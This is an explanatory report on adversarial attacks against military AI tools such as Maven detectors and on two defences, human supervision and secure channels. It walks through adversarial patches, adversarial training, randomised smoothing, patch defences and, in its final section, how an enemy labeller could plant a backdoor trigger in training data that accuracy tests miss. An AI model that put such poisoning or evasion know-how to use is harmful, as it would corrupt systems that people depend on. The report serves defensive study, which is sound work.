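# Human supervision and secure channels as defences of military AI against adversarial attack

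## Military AI tools, the threats to them and the two defences

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to work through more information than their staffs can read or watch. The software finds objects in imagery, ranks possible targets and summarises reports, and commanders act on the results. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such software produce wrong output by changing its inputs, corrupting its training data or tampering with the software itself. Military policy and commentary often discuss two defences. One is human supervision, in which experts watch the tool closely and decide what happens. The other is a secure channel, a protected route by which all data enters and leaves the tool. How much either can do depends on where an attacker gets in, which depends on what the tools are and how information reaches them.

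### Three kinds of tool

A detector is a computer-vision model, meaning software that has learned from labelled pictures to recognise certain kinds of object. Given drone video of a road, it draws a box round each vehicle and attaches a label such as "truck". Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, which US forces used in the 2026 Iran war, contains such detectors. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how they find possible targets in live drone and satellite feeds and mark them with yellow boxes for analysts to review. The explainer relies partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the software, so it is a better guide to what Maven is meant to do than to how well it does it. Detectors are needed because satellites produce far more imagery than analysts can review. In 2022 the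 chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imagery company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from Maxar's satellites.

A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, and a person makes the decision. For example, a headquarters might know of twelve possible rocket launchers but be able to strike only three before nightfall. The software might score each site on how certain the identification is, how soon the launcher could fire and how close the nearest houses are, then list the twelve in order. Maven ranks options at a later step, after the user has picked a target. According to CSIS, it ranks the aircraft and other assets that could strike that target and lets the user compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

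A language-model assistant works with ordinary text. For example, an intelligence officer might give it forty patrol reports and ask which mention a certain bridge, and it would answer in a paragraph. Maven also has a tool for this, Maven Threads, which handles documents that users upload.

These tools increasingly pass their outputs to one another. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which a language-model agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next. In such a chain, a detector's mistake reaches the commander as fluent advice, two steps away from the image that caused it.

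### From the scene to the commander

For example, a drone might film a truck parked beside a barn. Its camera turns light from the truck into video frames and stamps each one with a time and a position. A radio link carries the frames to a ground station, where they enter a database alongside radar tracks, intercepted signals, maps and older reports. The version of Maven at US Central Command drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, according to reporting that CSIS cites. A detector, trained on pictures that people collected and labelled long before the flight, marks the truck. A decision-support system may combine that mark with an old report about the barn and move the site up its list, and an assistant may summarise the file. A commander then reads the result on a screen and decides.

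| Point | What happens there | Who could interfere, and how | What can go wrong without an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (before use) | People collect and label the examples from which the model learns | A supplier, a labeller or a stranger who posts pictures online: data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples | Wrong labels; too few pictures of snow, night or newer vehicles |
| Scene | The truck stands in view | Enemy troops on the spot: camouflage, decoys, or an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a model misread what its camera records | Smoke, shadow, civilians who drive similar trucks |
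| Sensor | The camera records the truck and adds time and position | Enemy units in range: lasers that dazzle the camera, false navigation signals that shift the position. A supplier: altered parts | A dirty lens, a wrong clock |
| Link | Radio or cable carries the data | Enemy electronic-warfare units: jamming, eavesdropping, forged or replayed messages | Lost frames, delay |
| Database | The system stores the data and matches it with other records | Intruders and disloyal insiders: altered records. Enemy authors: false reports, or prompt injection, text that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction | Stale records; two places or people that share a name |
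| Model | Software produces a label, a ranking or a summary | A supplier or intruder: an altered model or update. Anyone who can query the model many times: a map of its weak points | Coding errors; conditions unlike the training data |
| Screen | The interface shows the result | Intruders and insiders: a changed display | A layout that hides doubt, or the age of the information |
| Commander | A person reads the result and decides | Enemy deception staffs: the same false story by several routes | Haste, fatigue, missing background |

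Most of these causes appear in two published lists. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), says that causes of failure include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, degraded communications, coding errors, cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Shaza Arif's essay *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), published on the Australian Department of Defence's website The Forge, lists sensors, communication links and the places where people store and label data as targets. Arif also classifies attacks by timing. Poisoning happens while the model is being trained. Evasion and extraction happen after training. In evasion, the attacker alters an input rather than the training data. In extraction, the attacker queries the model repeatedly to obtain sensitive information.

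The points of attack differ in how much an attacker must do beforehand. To change a database record, an enemy has to break into a network or recruit someone with access. He can change the scene without any such access, for example by parking a wooden truck in a field. He only has to be present, as he usually is on ground he holds.

### Three risks

Manipulation covers every case in which an enemy tries to make the tool's output wrong, including the wooden truck, the forged message and the poisoned training set. Poisoning belongs here rather than under bad training data because, although the damage is in the data, a hostile act caused it and it makes sense to look for the culprit.

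Training data can cause errors in a military AI tool without any enemy action. A detector may have learned from pictures in which tired labellers marked tractors as armoured vehicles. Correctly labelled pictures can also cause errors if they come from the wrong place, as when a model trained on summer images of a desert is used over a snow-covered forest. This second problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model learned and those in which a force uses it. In both cases the errors are unplanned, and the tool may repeat them every time the conditions recur.

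When context is misread, an accurate output can still mislead. The detector correctly reports a military truck, but the barn has become an aid station and the truck is carrying wounded. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, gives an example in which the information goes out of date. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The original report was true and the commander's approval was sound for the formation it described, but it is unclear whether that approval extends to any single tank in the area.

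An enemy can exploit all three causes of error. He will move in snow if he learns that a detector fails there, and he can send harmless trucks to a certain barn if he knows that analysts treat every truck near it as hostile. Sorting errors by cause is still useful because a defence can remove one cause but not another. For example, encrypting the drone's video does not help a detector that was never trained on images of snow.

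### Human supervision

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves. One example is a targeting tool whose yellow boxes lead to no action until an analyst confirms them. A system has a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor halts it works this way because the missiles would arrive before anyone could approve each shot.

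The US Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but the operator can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Just Security matches "human in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "human on the loop" to the operator-supervised one, and criticises people for using such terms interchangeably. The Altius drone, from the US company Anduril, is hard to classify. It can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. The category depends on how a force operates the drone,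 so a new procedure could change it without any change to the hardware.

Outside weapons policy, "in the loop" has an even looser meaning. *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a blog post from the British AI-security research body LASR, applies the phrase to operators who can supervise, intervene or override, so it also covers "human on the loop".

US policy does not require a human in the loop for weapons, although many people believe it does, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The Department of Defense's directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what level is appropriate. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover a tool that only ranks targets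 or summarises reports. The wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in September, but no new text appears to be public.

Under close expert supervision, someone who understands both the subject and the tool's known faults helps choose and check the training data, watches the outputs as they come, tests doubtful ones against other evidence and makes the final decision. This is more than having the power to approve or stop, since an exhausted officer who accepts every yellow box within a second is still a human in the loop. LASR lists much the same tasks but joins them with "or", so a person who did only one would qualify. The stricter version, which requires all of them, is the one worth testing because it gives the defence its best chance.

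It is reasonable to expect supervision to work because people do not share a model's weaknesses. If a pattern makes a detector miss a truck, a person can still see the truck. The philosopher David Danks makes this argument in IEEE Spectrum for keeping humans in or on the loop. An expert also knows things that were never built into the software, and can refuse to act.

### Secure channels

A secure channel is a route for data that limits who can send, read or change it. It has three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and machines can read the data. Integrity means that nobody can change the data without the receiver noticing. Authenticity of origin means that the receiver can confirm who sent it.

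Encryption provides confidentiality by scrambling a message so that only the holder of the right key can restore it. A common technique provides both integrity and authenticity. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver, then attaches the tag to the message. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the two tags. If anyone has altered even one character on the way, or if the sender did not hold the key, the tags will almost certainly differ and the receiver will reject the message. A counter inside the message lets the receiver detect a genuine transmission that an enemy has recorded and sent again. For the drone over the barn, these measures mean that the enemy cannot watch the video, edit the truck out of it or send in video from a drone that does not exist.

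Jamming can block even a perfectly encrypted link and stop the video from arriving, so engineers treat availability as a separate property. The other three properties do not cover whether the content is true either.

Armed forces also protect data by isolating it. CSIS notes that Maven runs on classified networks, which are closed off from the public internet. Rules about what staff may enter into a tool also protect confidentiality. *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a MeriTalk news report, describes guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 and forbids developers to enter non-public information into generative AI tools unless those tools are on the department's own systems and have its approval. The guidance also requires teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. This is a form of provenance, the record of where data came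 from and what has happened to it since. The guidance covers writing software, not targeting, but it already combines the two defences by treating AI-generated code as unverified input and requiring a person to approve changes to functions critical to safety or security.

The argument for secure channels is that an enemy who cannot read, alter or forge the data loses the most direct ways to mislead the tool from a distance. Cryptographic checks also run at machine speed on every message, so they do not depend on an operator's attention.

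### What counts as success

A defence succeeds if it leads to fewer wrong actions without causing unacceptable delays or too many missed targets. The second condition is necessary because a force could avoid every wrong strike by never firing. In its directive, the Department of Defense similarly asks for the risk of unintended engagements to fall to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. For the tools described here, "wrong action" must also include mistakes other than strikes, because a commander who trusts a false summary may send troops down a mined road or leave a real launcher alone.

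In an invented example, a detector scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It flags 90 launchers and 30 harmless trucks. Without a check, the force would attack the 30 trucks and miss 10 launchers. An expert then reviews each flag for two minutes and rejects 25, correctly ruling out 20 trucks but wrongly ruling out 5 launchers.

| | Wrong vehicles attacked | Launchers missed | Review time |
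|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 30 | 10 | none |
| Detector with reviewer | 10 | 15 | 4 hours |

Wrong attacks fall by two thirds, but five more launchers are missed and the process takes four hours longer. Most commanders would accept that trade-off for fixed depots, though human supervision could be worthless against launchers that drive away after ten minutes. A secure channel involves a similar trade-off. A rule that discards every message without a valid tag keeps out forgeries, but it also discards a genuine warning from an allied unit whose keys have expired.

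Human supervision also requires more staff. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people, using Maven, matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. A force that hired enough experts to re-examine everything the software did would lose much of that saving. Writing in The Forge, Arif makes the same complaint about speed. She counts a human in the loop among the main ways to reduce the threat, but warns that it may deprive commanders of the advantage for which they bought the software. LASR concludes that a human in the loop suits low-risk, slower work and must be combined with other safeguards elsewhere. The Arif and LASR pieces are both short essays that argue from principle and report no measurements.

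Any measurement of a defence also has to take place under attack. A reviewer who catches 20 of 30 ordinary mistakes may catch far fewer when an enemy has chosen the mistakes to get past a reviewer. The Department of Defense asks for weapons that work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The same test is fair for a defence, which should be judged by how many wrong actions remain once the enemy knows about it.

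## Altering what a model sees, and hardening the model against it

An enemy with access to the scene, the link or the database can try to make a detector miss a truck in plain view. He uses an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model err. The alteration may be a faint change to every pixel or a bright printed sheet on the truck's roof, and a defence against one may be useless against the other.

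### Why a small change can flip the answer

Software represents a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which here run from 0 to 1. The list is written x and the model's answer f(x). Under the strict definition, a change δ turns a correctly labelled picture into an adversarial example if f(x + δ) differs from f(x) while the size of δ stays within a limit ε. Researchers usually measure size either as the largest change to any single number or as a straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The limit is there because the picture should still show the same thing, and without it, painting a truck out of the picture would count as an adversarial example.

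Small changes to a picture can change a model's answer because a picture contains so many numbers. A picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000, three for each pixel. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results and answers "truck" if the total is above zero. A certain truck gets a total of 1. The attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every number that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by only 0.00001, but all 120,000 together lower it by 1.2. The total falls to −0.2 and the model no longer answers "truck", although no number has changed by more than a hundredth of the range from dark to bright.

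Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.0035, some 350 times less. This is why a model can cope well with ordinary camera noise but fail against noise an attacker has chosen. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many behave roughly like one over very small changes. This is the usual intuition, though researchers still debate the full explanation. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) credits Christian Szegedy and his colleagues with first showing that changes invisible to people could make an image model give wrong labels with high confidence.

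The attacker has to know the model's weights to push every number the right way. In a white-box attack, he has the complete model and can calculate the best direction. In a black-box attack, he doesn't have it, so he may build his example against a similar model and hope that it transfers to the target. Most of the striking results come from white-box tests. Du and colleagues defend white-box testing as the worst case for the defender, and note that it is realistic when a detector comes from a public, open-source release.

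### Edited pixels and printed patterns

An attacker who edits pixels alters the image after the camera has recorded it, so he needs access to the link or the database. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, doubt that many attackers would do this, because someone who has broken into a network can do more damage in other ways than by adding faint noise to its images. They allow for one exception, in which one service collects the images, another analyses them, and the attacker sits between the two. A secure channel addresses that case, because the receiver would notice that the file had been altered.

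A secure channel does not protect against a change to the scene itself, because the camera accurately records what the enemy has put there. One such change is an adversarial patch, which is printed and placed in the scene. The attacker can give the pixels inside the patch any value but leaves those outside it unchanged. Unlike faint noise, a patch is therefore limited in area rather than in the size of each change. The result may be garish, though a reviewer might still not notice it.

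*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of patches. Hiding attacks stop a model from detecting an object that is there, while appearing attacks make it detect one that is not. A wooden decoy truck can also cause a false detection, but it works by looking like a truck, so it can fool people too, and its builder needs no knowledge of the software. Hartnett and colleagues sensibly argue that a patch is only interesting if it works better than the cheap methods that already exist. An army can already hide a truck under a tarpaulin, for example. Their patches failed, so they did not run that comparison.

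A printed pattern also faces physical limits that edited pixels do not. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed their patches around three of these limits: a printer can reproduce only some colours, a vehicle has only so much flat surface, and a camera high above the ground loses fine detail. In one of their settings, the pattern was 2 metres wide with 256 cells along each side, and each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground. The whole pattern was therefore about 36 pixels wide, and each pixel blended roughly seven cells in each direction, so any part of the attack that depended on single cells was lost before the image reached the model.

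### Results outdoors

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used full knowledge of the target model to attack YOLOv3, a 2018 detector they had adapted to find cars from above. YOLOv3 gives each box it draws an objectness score, its confidence that the box contains an object, and Woo and Lee optimised their patterns to lower that score. They tried one patch on the car's roof, three strips around the car, and two strips along its sides. In the digital test, they inserted each pattern into photographs of a side street. Their main measure was the percentage fall in each car's score, averaged over all the cars. They also measured average precision, which combines how many of the cars the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, and which was 56.22% without any patch.

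| Placement | Average fall in score | Fall with a random pattern | Average precision | Average precision with a random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.59% | 29.06% | 5.98% | 20.01% |
| Three strips around the car | 85.51% | 20.65% | 7.46% | 27.28% |
| Two strips at the sides | 67.43% | 15.66% | 10.85% | 39.65% |

The random patterns matter as much as the 85.51% figure because they show that covering part of the scene with any busy pattern does some of the damage, and that the optimised design does much more. The best placement also depends on the measure, since the roof patch left the lowest average precision. Woo and Lee's conclusion about weather depends on the measure too. They concluded that simulating rain, fog and snow while designing a patch did not help, because those patches lowered the scores less, but by average precision those patches did more damage in all three placements.

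The outdoor test measured each patch's effect by dividing the mean score in frames with the printed patch by the mean score in frames without it. A ratio of 0.25 means that the patch reduced the car's score to a quarter. In the side street, roof patches gave ratios of 0.197 to 0.343. Strips around the car, the best design in the computer tests, had a weaker effect, with ratios of 0.429 and 0.748. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, whereas strips on the ground depend on exact alignment.

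These outdoor figures are older than the paper. Its table caption cites Du and colleagues, and the ratios and video frame counts match the 2021 study exactly. The two papers should therefore count as one outdoor experiment, to which the newer paper adds a digital study. The low range also comes only from the side street, filmed from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up. In a car park filmed by a drone from 60 metres, the three roof patches gave ratios of 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746.

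The practical effect of such a ratio depends on the threshold above which the detector reports a car. Du and colleagues used 0.5 when annotating their images. In one of their examples, strips around a car cut its score from 0.914 to 0.288, so the detector would no longer report it. A car that starts at 0.9 and keeps 0.746 of its score still scores 0.67, so the detector would still report it.

The experiment shows that a printed pattern can push an older detector's score for a real car below the detection threshold, from a few dozen metres, if the attacker knows the detector completely. Du and colleagues also optimised each pattern on photographs of the same street or car park where they later tested it. An army on its own ground could easily take such photographs, but obtaining the enemy's model would be harder. They used only three cars and did not print a random pattern for comparison,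 so the outdoor ratios do not separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering a roof. The experiment does not give a failure rate for a fielded military system, and according to the *SABER* programme page of DARPA, the US military's research agency, nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings.

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, got a very different result. They put patches about 1.2 metres square on the roof of a Jeep, and others on the ground along its route, while a drone filmed it in the California desert, mostly from about 120 metres. Their four target models were versions of another well-known detector, Faster R-CNN. In computer tests, the average precision of the model adapted to drone pictures fell from 0.71 to 0.14 with a small patch and to 0.02 with a larger one, while random patterns had no effect. Recall, the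 share of real vehicles that the model found, barely changed, so the patch worked mainly by adding false detections around a vehicle that the model still detected. Outdoors, the team could not find a single frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

Close-up photographs of the printed patches still produced false detections, so misprinting alone does not explain their failure. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the change of scale was responsible. At the resolution of the satellite images used to design it, one small patch would have covered a square 48 metres wide, about forty times the width of the printed sheet. In a digital check, resizing either the patch or the picture to 89.5% cancelled the effect. The team had little computing power and designed few patches to tolerate changes of size, so a better-funded attacker might do better. They also warn that they did not explore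 the possible conditions systematically.

The two outdoor tests can both be right because their conditions differed. Du and colleagues filmed from a third to a half of the height that Hartnett and colleagues used, designed each pattern for the place where they used it, and directly targeted the score that determines whether the model detects a car. Hartnett and colleagues tested patterns developed from other image collections in an unfamiliar desert. A military attacker may more often face the second situation, since he rarely chooses the height of the enemy's drone.

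More recent tests have not settled the question. Shrestha and colleagues compared each decal with a control of the same size. In simulation, the decals raised no detector's failure rate by more than 2.6 percentage points over the control, although some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, did worse. They conclude that most of the decals' apparent success against detectors comes from adding any object to the scene. Their printed decals had no detectable effect outdoors, but that test could only show that the true rate was below 13.3%, so it did not rule out the 12.1% predicted by the simulation.

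Other work from 2025 and 2026 covers the whole vehicle in a pattern and reports higher figures, but on very small model vehicles. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of about 66% to 73% for a 1:18 scale model, lower than in simulation. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) placed a printed car 18 centimetres long in front of projected photographs, with too few test images to calculate average precision reliably. Tests on model cars can show that a pattern survives printing and a change of angle, but not how haze, glare and a hundred metres of air affect it. *VFACamou* (2026) extends the idea to clothing meant to mislead both detectors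 and human observers in drone reconnaissance.

On present evidence, a printed patch can fool a detector that views it from the air, but not reliably. An attacker would have to know a good deal about the detector and the viewing height, and would not find out whether the patch had worked until the enemy fired or flew on. These difficulties help the defender, but they are a poor reason to leave a model unprotected, since the failures came from small research teams and an army could make many more attempts.

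### Training on attacked pictures

The most direct way to harden a model is to include attacked pictures in its training. Adversarial training sets this up as a min-max problem, in which one calculation looks for the worst change and another makes the model withstand it:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's adjustable settings, y for the correct label of picture x, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The average runs over all the training pictures. For each picture, the inner part searches for the change within the limit ε that raises the loss most. The outer part then adjusts the settings to lower that worst-case loss. Ordinary training leaves out the inner search. If the search takes ten steps per picture, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as it would without it.

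A hardened model also usually does worse on ordinary pictures. In an invented example, a detector can recognise trucks by texture or by outline. Using the fine texture of the paint and canvas, it is right on 98 of 100 ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse this cue with a change too small to see. Using the outline, it is right on only 90, but no small change can disguise the outline. Ordinary training favours texture, so the model is right on 98% of ordinary pictures and never right under attack. Adversarial training favours the outline, which lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by eight percentage points, to 90%, but keeps it at 90% under attack.

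Whether hardening is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures depends on how often the enemy attacks. With these numbers, the hardened model gets more pictures right only if the enemy alters more than about 8% of them. But this comparison understates the benefit of hardening because it counts every error equally. The enemy will alter the few pictures that show his launchers, and a commander may accept many small errors elsewhere to avoid missing those.

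The more serious objection is that training protects a model only against the kinds of changes it included. A model trained to withstand faint noise will not necessarily withstand a bright square on a roof. Adding such patches to the training helps, but has limits. *IPG* (2025), which proposes a way to generate more varied patches, warns that the usual ones appear in certain places and shapes, so a model may learn to resist only those. Making a new patch for every training step would be better, but an object can be anywhere in the image, and *IPG* calls the number of combinations impractical. Woo and Lee recommend training aerial detectors on patches both on and around vehicles, but did not test whether this works.

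### A guarantee and its limits

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing gives some assurance, within narrow limits, about attacks that nobody tried. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), whose standard deviation σ sets how strong the noise is.

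Suppose that the leading label wins at least a share pA of the noisy copies and that no other label wins more than a share pB. Then no change with a straight-line size below R can alter the final answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, turning 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into about 1.28 and 0.1 into about −1.28. The formula comes from the worst effect a change of size r can have. The change shifts every noisy copy by r, which can lower the leader's position on the curve by up to r/σ and raise the runner-up's by up to the same amount. R is the value of r at which the two positions are equal in this worst case, which happens when r/σ is half the original gap between them.

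With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the gap is about 2.56 and R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 numbers. If an attacker shifts each by 0.3, the straight-line size of the change is 0.3 × √7,500, or about 26, which is forty times the guaranteed radius. To stay inside the radius, the attacker could shift all 7,500 numbers by no more than about 0.007 each, which is less than two of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file stores brightness, or shift just four numbers, barely more than one pixel, by 0.3.

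More noise extends the radius but soon destroys the picture. Even if the classifier gave the leading label to 999 of every 1,000 noisy copies, a radius of 26 would require σ of about 8.4, over eight times the range from black to white. No classifier could recognise anything through that much noise. A patch that falls outside the radius may still fail, but the proof does not cover it.

The method can also be slow. If the software needs 1,000 noisy copies and each takes 20 milliseconds, one picture takes 20 seconds unless many processors share the work. The guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, because the software estimates the shares from a sample. It guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. For a drone operator, the method protects against faint edits to the video, a threat that authenticating the link already reduces, but it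 offers very little protection against anything the enemy can print.

### Defences built for patches

A defence can try to find a patch in the picture and blank it out before the detector runs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded part of the early research on testing such attacks and defences through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019. GARD supported public tools, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (the software library Hartnett and colleagues used to make their patches) and Apricot (a collection of 1,011 photographs of printed patches). The collection that Zheng and colleagues built for their 2025 comparison is much larger, with 94,000 images.

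That comparison is the best guide to how well patch defences work, although it covers pedestrians rather than vehicles seen from the air. Zheng and colleagues tested eleven defences on eleven detectors, using thirteen attack methods. Without a defence, average precision under hiding attacks was 30.74% across the detectors. Nine of the defences raised it to between 56.23% and 76.53%. The best was NutNet, which looks for regions that do not resemble normal images and takes about 70 milliseconds per picture. PAD scored within half a percentage point of NutNet but needed about 30 seconds per picture, far too long for live video.

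The ranking changes when the attacker knows about the defence and designs a patch to get past it. Such adaptive attacks easily defeated several of the defences. PAD held up well because it relies on a large, complicated model that is hard to optimise against. But it did badly with printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the picture. A force that wants a defence to be fast, reliable outdoors and hard to get around cannot choose one from this comparison's ranking alone.

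Natural-looking patches, which may resemble a dog or a cartoon, are another difficulty. NutNet raised average precision by only 7 points against one such type, compared with 31 points against a more obviously artificial type. However, the natural-looking patch was a much weaker attack. Undefended detectors scored 73.48% against it and 36.57% against the artificial one. Attackers seem to lose some effectiveness when they make a patch look natural. Retraining the defences on more varied patches improved results by about 15 points on average, but the gains were uneven. Against a type of patch missing from the new training data, one defence improved from 4.17% to 71.29%, while another improved only from 18.29% to 22.36%.

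The tests of printed patches used a phone camera at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres. Attacks weakened with distance, as in the drone results, and defences did worst when the camera faced the patch almost directly. A drone above a roof patch has a similar view but from much farther away, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison on vehicles filmed from the air to find out.

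A few patch defences come with a proof. In one approach, the software covers part of the picture, runs the model, then moves the cover and repeats until it has hidden every place where a patch of a certain size could be. At least one of those runs must hide the patch completely. If the model would give the right answer under every cover on the clean picture, it also gives the right answer in that run. A patch that makes the model get the uncovered picture wrong therefore causes a disagreement between runs, and the software can raise an alarm.

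The proof depends on assumptions about the patch, which an enemy can violate. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), which works on this kind of alarm, tested mainly patches in a single square region and notes that larger models require more computation. Zheng and colleagues found that the computation required by ObjectSeeker, another defence with a proof, grows exponentially with the number of patches. Against a single patch, ObjectSeeker reached 69.16% average precision on one detector, while NutNet, which has no proof, reached 87.42%. A proof that assumes one square patch would not cover the three long strips that lowered scores most in Woo and Lee's digital test.

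### Comparing sensors and declining to answer

A pattern designed for a colour camera may not affect a thermal camera, which records heat, or radar, which records reflected radio waves. Arif recommends in The Forge that armed forces rely on independent kinds of sensor so that an attack on one does not disable the whole system. She also warns that tampered data can impair the software that combines the sensors' readings.

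How much a second sensor helps depends on the rule for combining the two, and no single rule is best against both hiding attacks and decoys. Suppose the sensors' errors are unrelated, and a roof patch hides a truck from the colour camera in 70% of frames while a thermal camera misses it in 10%. Under a lenient rule, where the system reports a truck if either sensor finds one, it misses the truck in only 7% of frames. Under a strict rule, where both sensors must agree, it misses the truck in 73%, so the patch works slightly better than it did against the colour camera alone. The strict rule gives better protection against false targets. If the two sensors mistake 3% and 4% of rocks for trucks, the lenient rule produces false reports for about 7% of rocks and the strict rule for about 0.1%.

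The calculation also assumes that the two cameras' misses are unrelated, but an enemy will try to make both cameras fail together. A truck in a garage is invisible to both, a thick cover over a cold engine can defeat both, and a decoy with a heater inside can fool both. None of these tricks requires knowledge of the model. The sensors also have to look at the same place at the same time, which takes aircraft and money.

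Video allows a less demanding comparison, between one frame and the next. Woo and Lee suggest checking whether a detection flickers unusually, since a patch may suppress the score in some frames and not in others. They also suggest combining several detectors so the system relies less on a single objectness score. This should help most if a pattern made for one detector does not transfer to the rest. Shrestha and colleagues found small effects across several detectors, which gives this some support, though an attacker who knows all the detectors can optimise against all of them together.

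The last option is to have the model abstain when its confidence is low and pass the picture to a person or another sensor. A detector could report everything that scores above 0.5, send anything between 0.2 and 0.5 for review and ignore the rest. The picture of the car whose score fell from 0.914 to 0.288 would then go to an analyst instead of being ignored. Randomised smoothing can work the same way, with the model abstaining when the vote among the noisy copies is close.

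Abstention works only when the attack leaves the model unsure, and Szegedy found that models can be wrong with high confidence. An attack that hides an object can also push its score below the doubtful band. The white car in the shade kept less than a fifth of its score outdoors, so a starting score of 0.9 would drop to about 0.18 and nobody would look at the car. Lowering the bottom of the band catches more of these cars but also brings in sheds, shadows and rocks. If the drone sends 1,000 frames an hour for analysis and each contains five doubtful objects, an analyst who spends two seconds on each object needs nearly three hours to clear one hour of video. The enemy can cheaply add to this work by leaving printed sheets in empty fields, even if the sheets hide nothing.

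## Poisoned and unrepresentative training data

Unlike an adversarial patch on a roof, which attacks a trained model, poisoned or unrepresentative training data introduces faults during training, before the drone takes off.

### How planted examples teach a hidden response

Armed forces get some of their training data from archives of their own drone video, which they pay contractors to label. They can also download collections that other people have assembled from the web. For language tools, they may adapt a model that a company has already trained on public text. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists several US examples, including Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that the company Scale AI adapted for military planning.

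Suppose a contractor supplies 20,000 labelled pictures for a truck detector, and one of its labellers works for the enemy. He adds another 200 pictures of trucks with an orange square on the roof and labels them as empty fields. Training adjusts the model's settings until its answers match as many labels as possible. The wheels, cab and canvas that indicate a truck in other pictures give the wrong label for these 200, so the model learns to report nothing when a picture contains an orange square. This doesn't reduce its accuracy on the other pictures, because none of them contains such a square. Researchers call a hidden response that appears only when a certain trigger is present a backdoor. The enemy can later paint orange squares on the launchers he wants to hide.

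An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor. Engineers test a model on pictures they kept out of training. If those come from another source, none will have an orange square, and the poisoned model might score 96%, just as a clean one would. If the engineers instead set aside a random tenth of the contractor's 20,200 pictures, about 20 of the planted ones will be in the test with their false labels, and the test will count the model's failure to spot those trucks as correct. Cruder poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, is easier to catch because it lowers the score.

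An attacker who poisons training data doesn't need to know anything about the finished model, unlike one who designs an adversarial patch. He can choose any pattern, and the model learns to respond to it during training. But he has to get access to the data, perhaps years before the war, and he can't be sure that anyone will use it.

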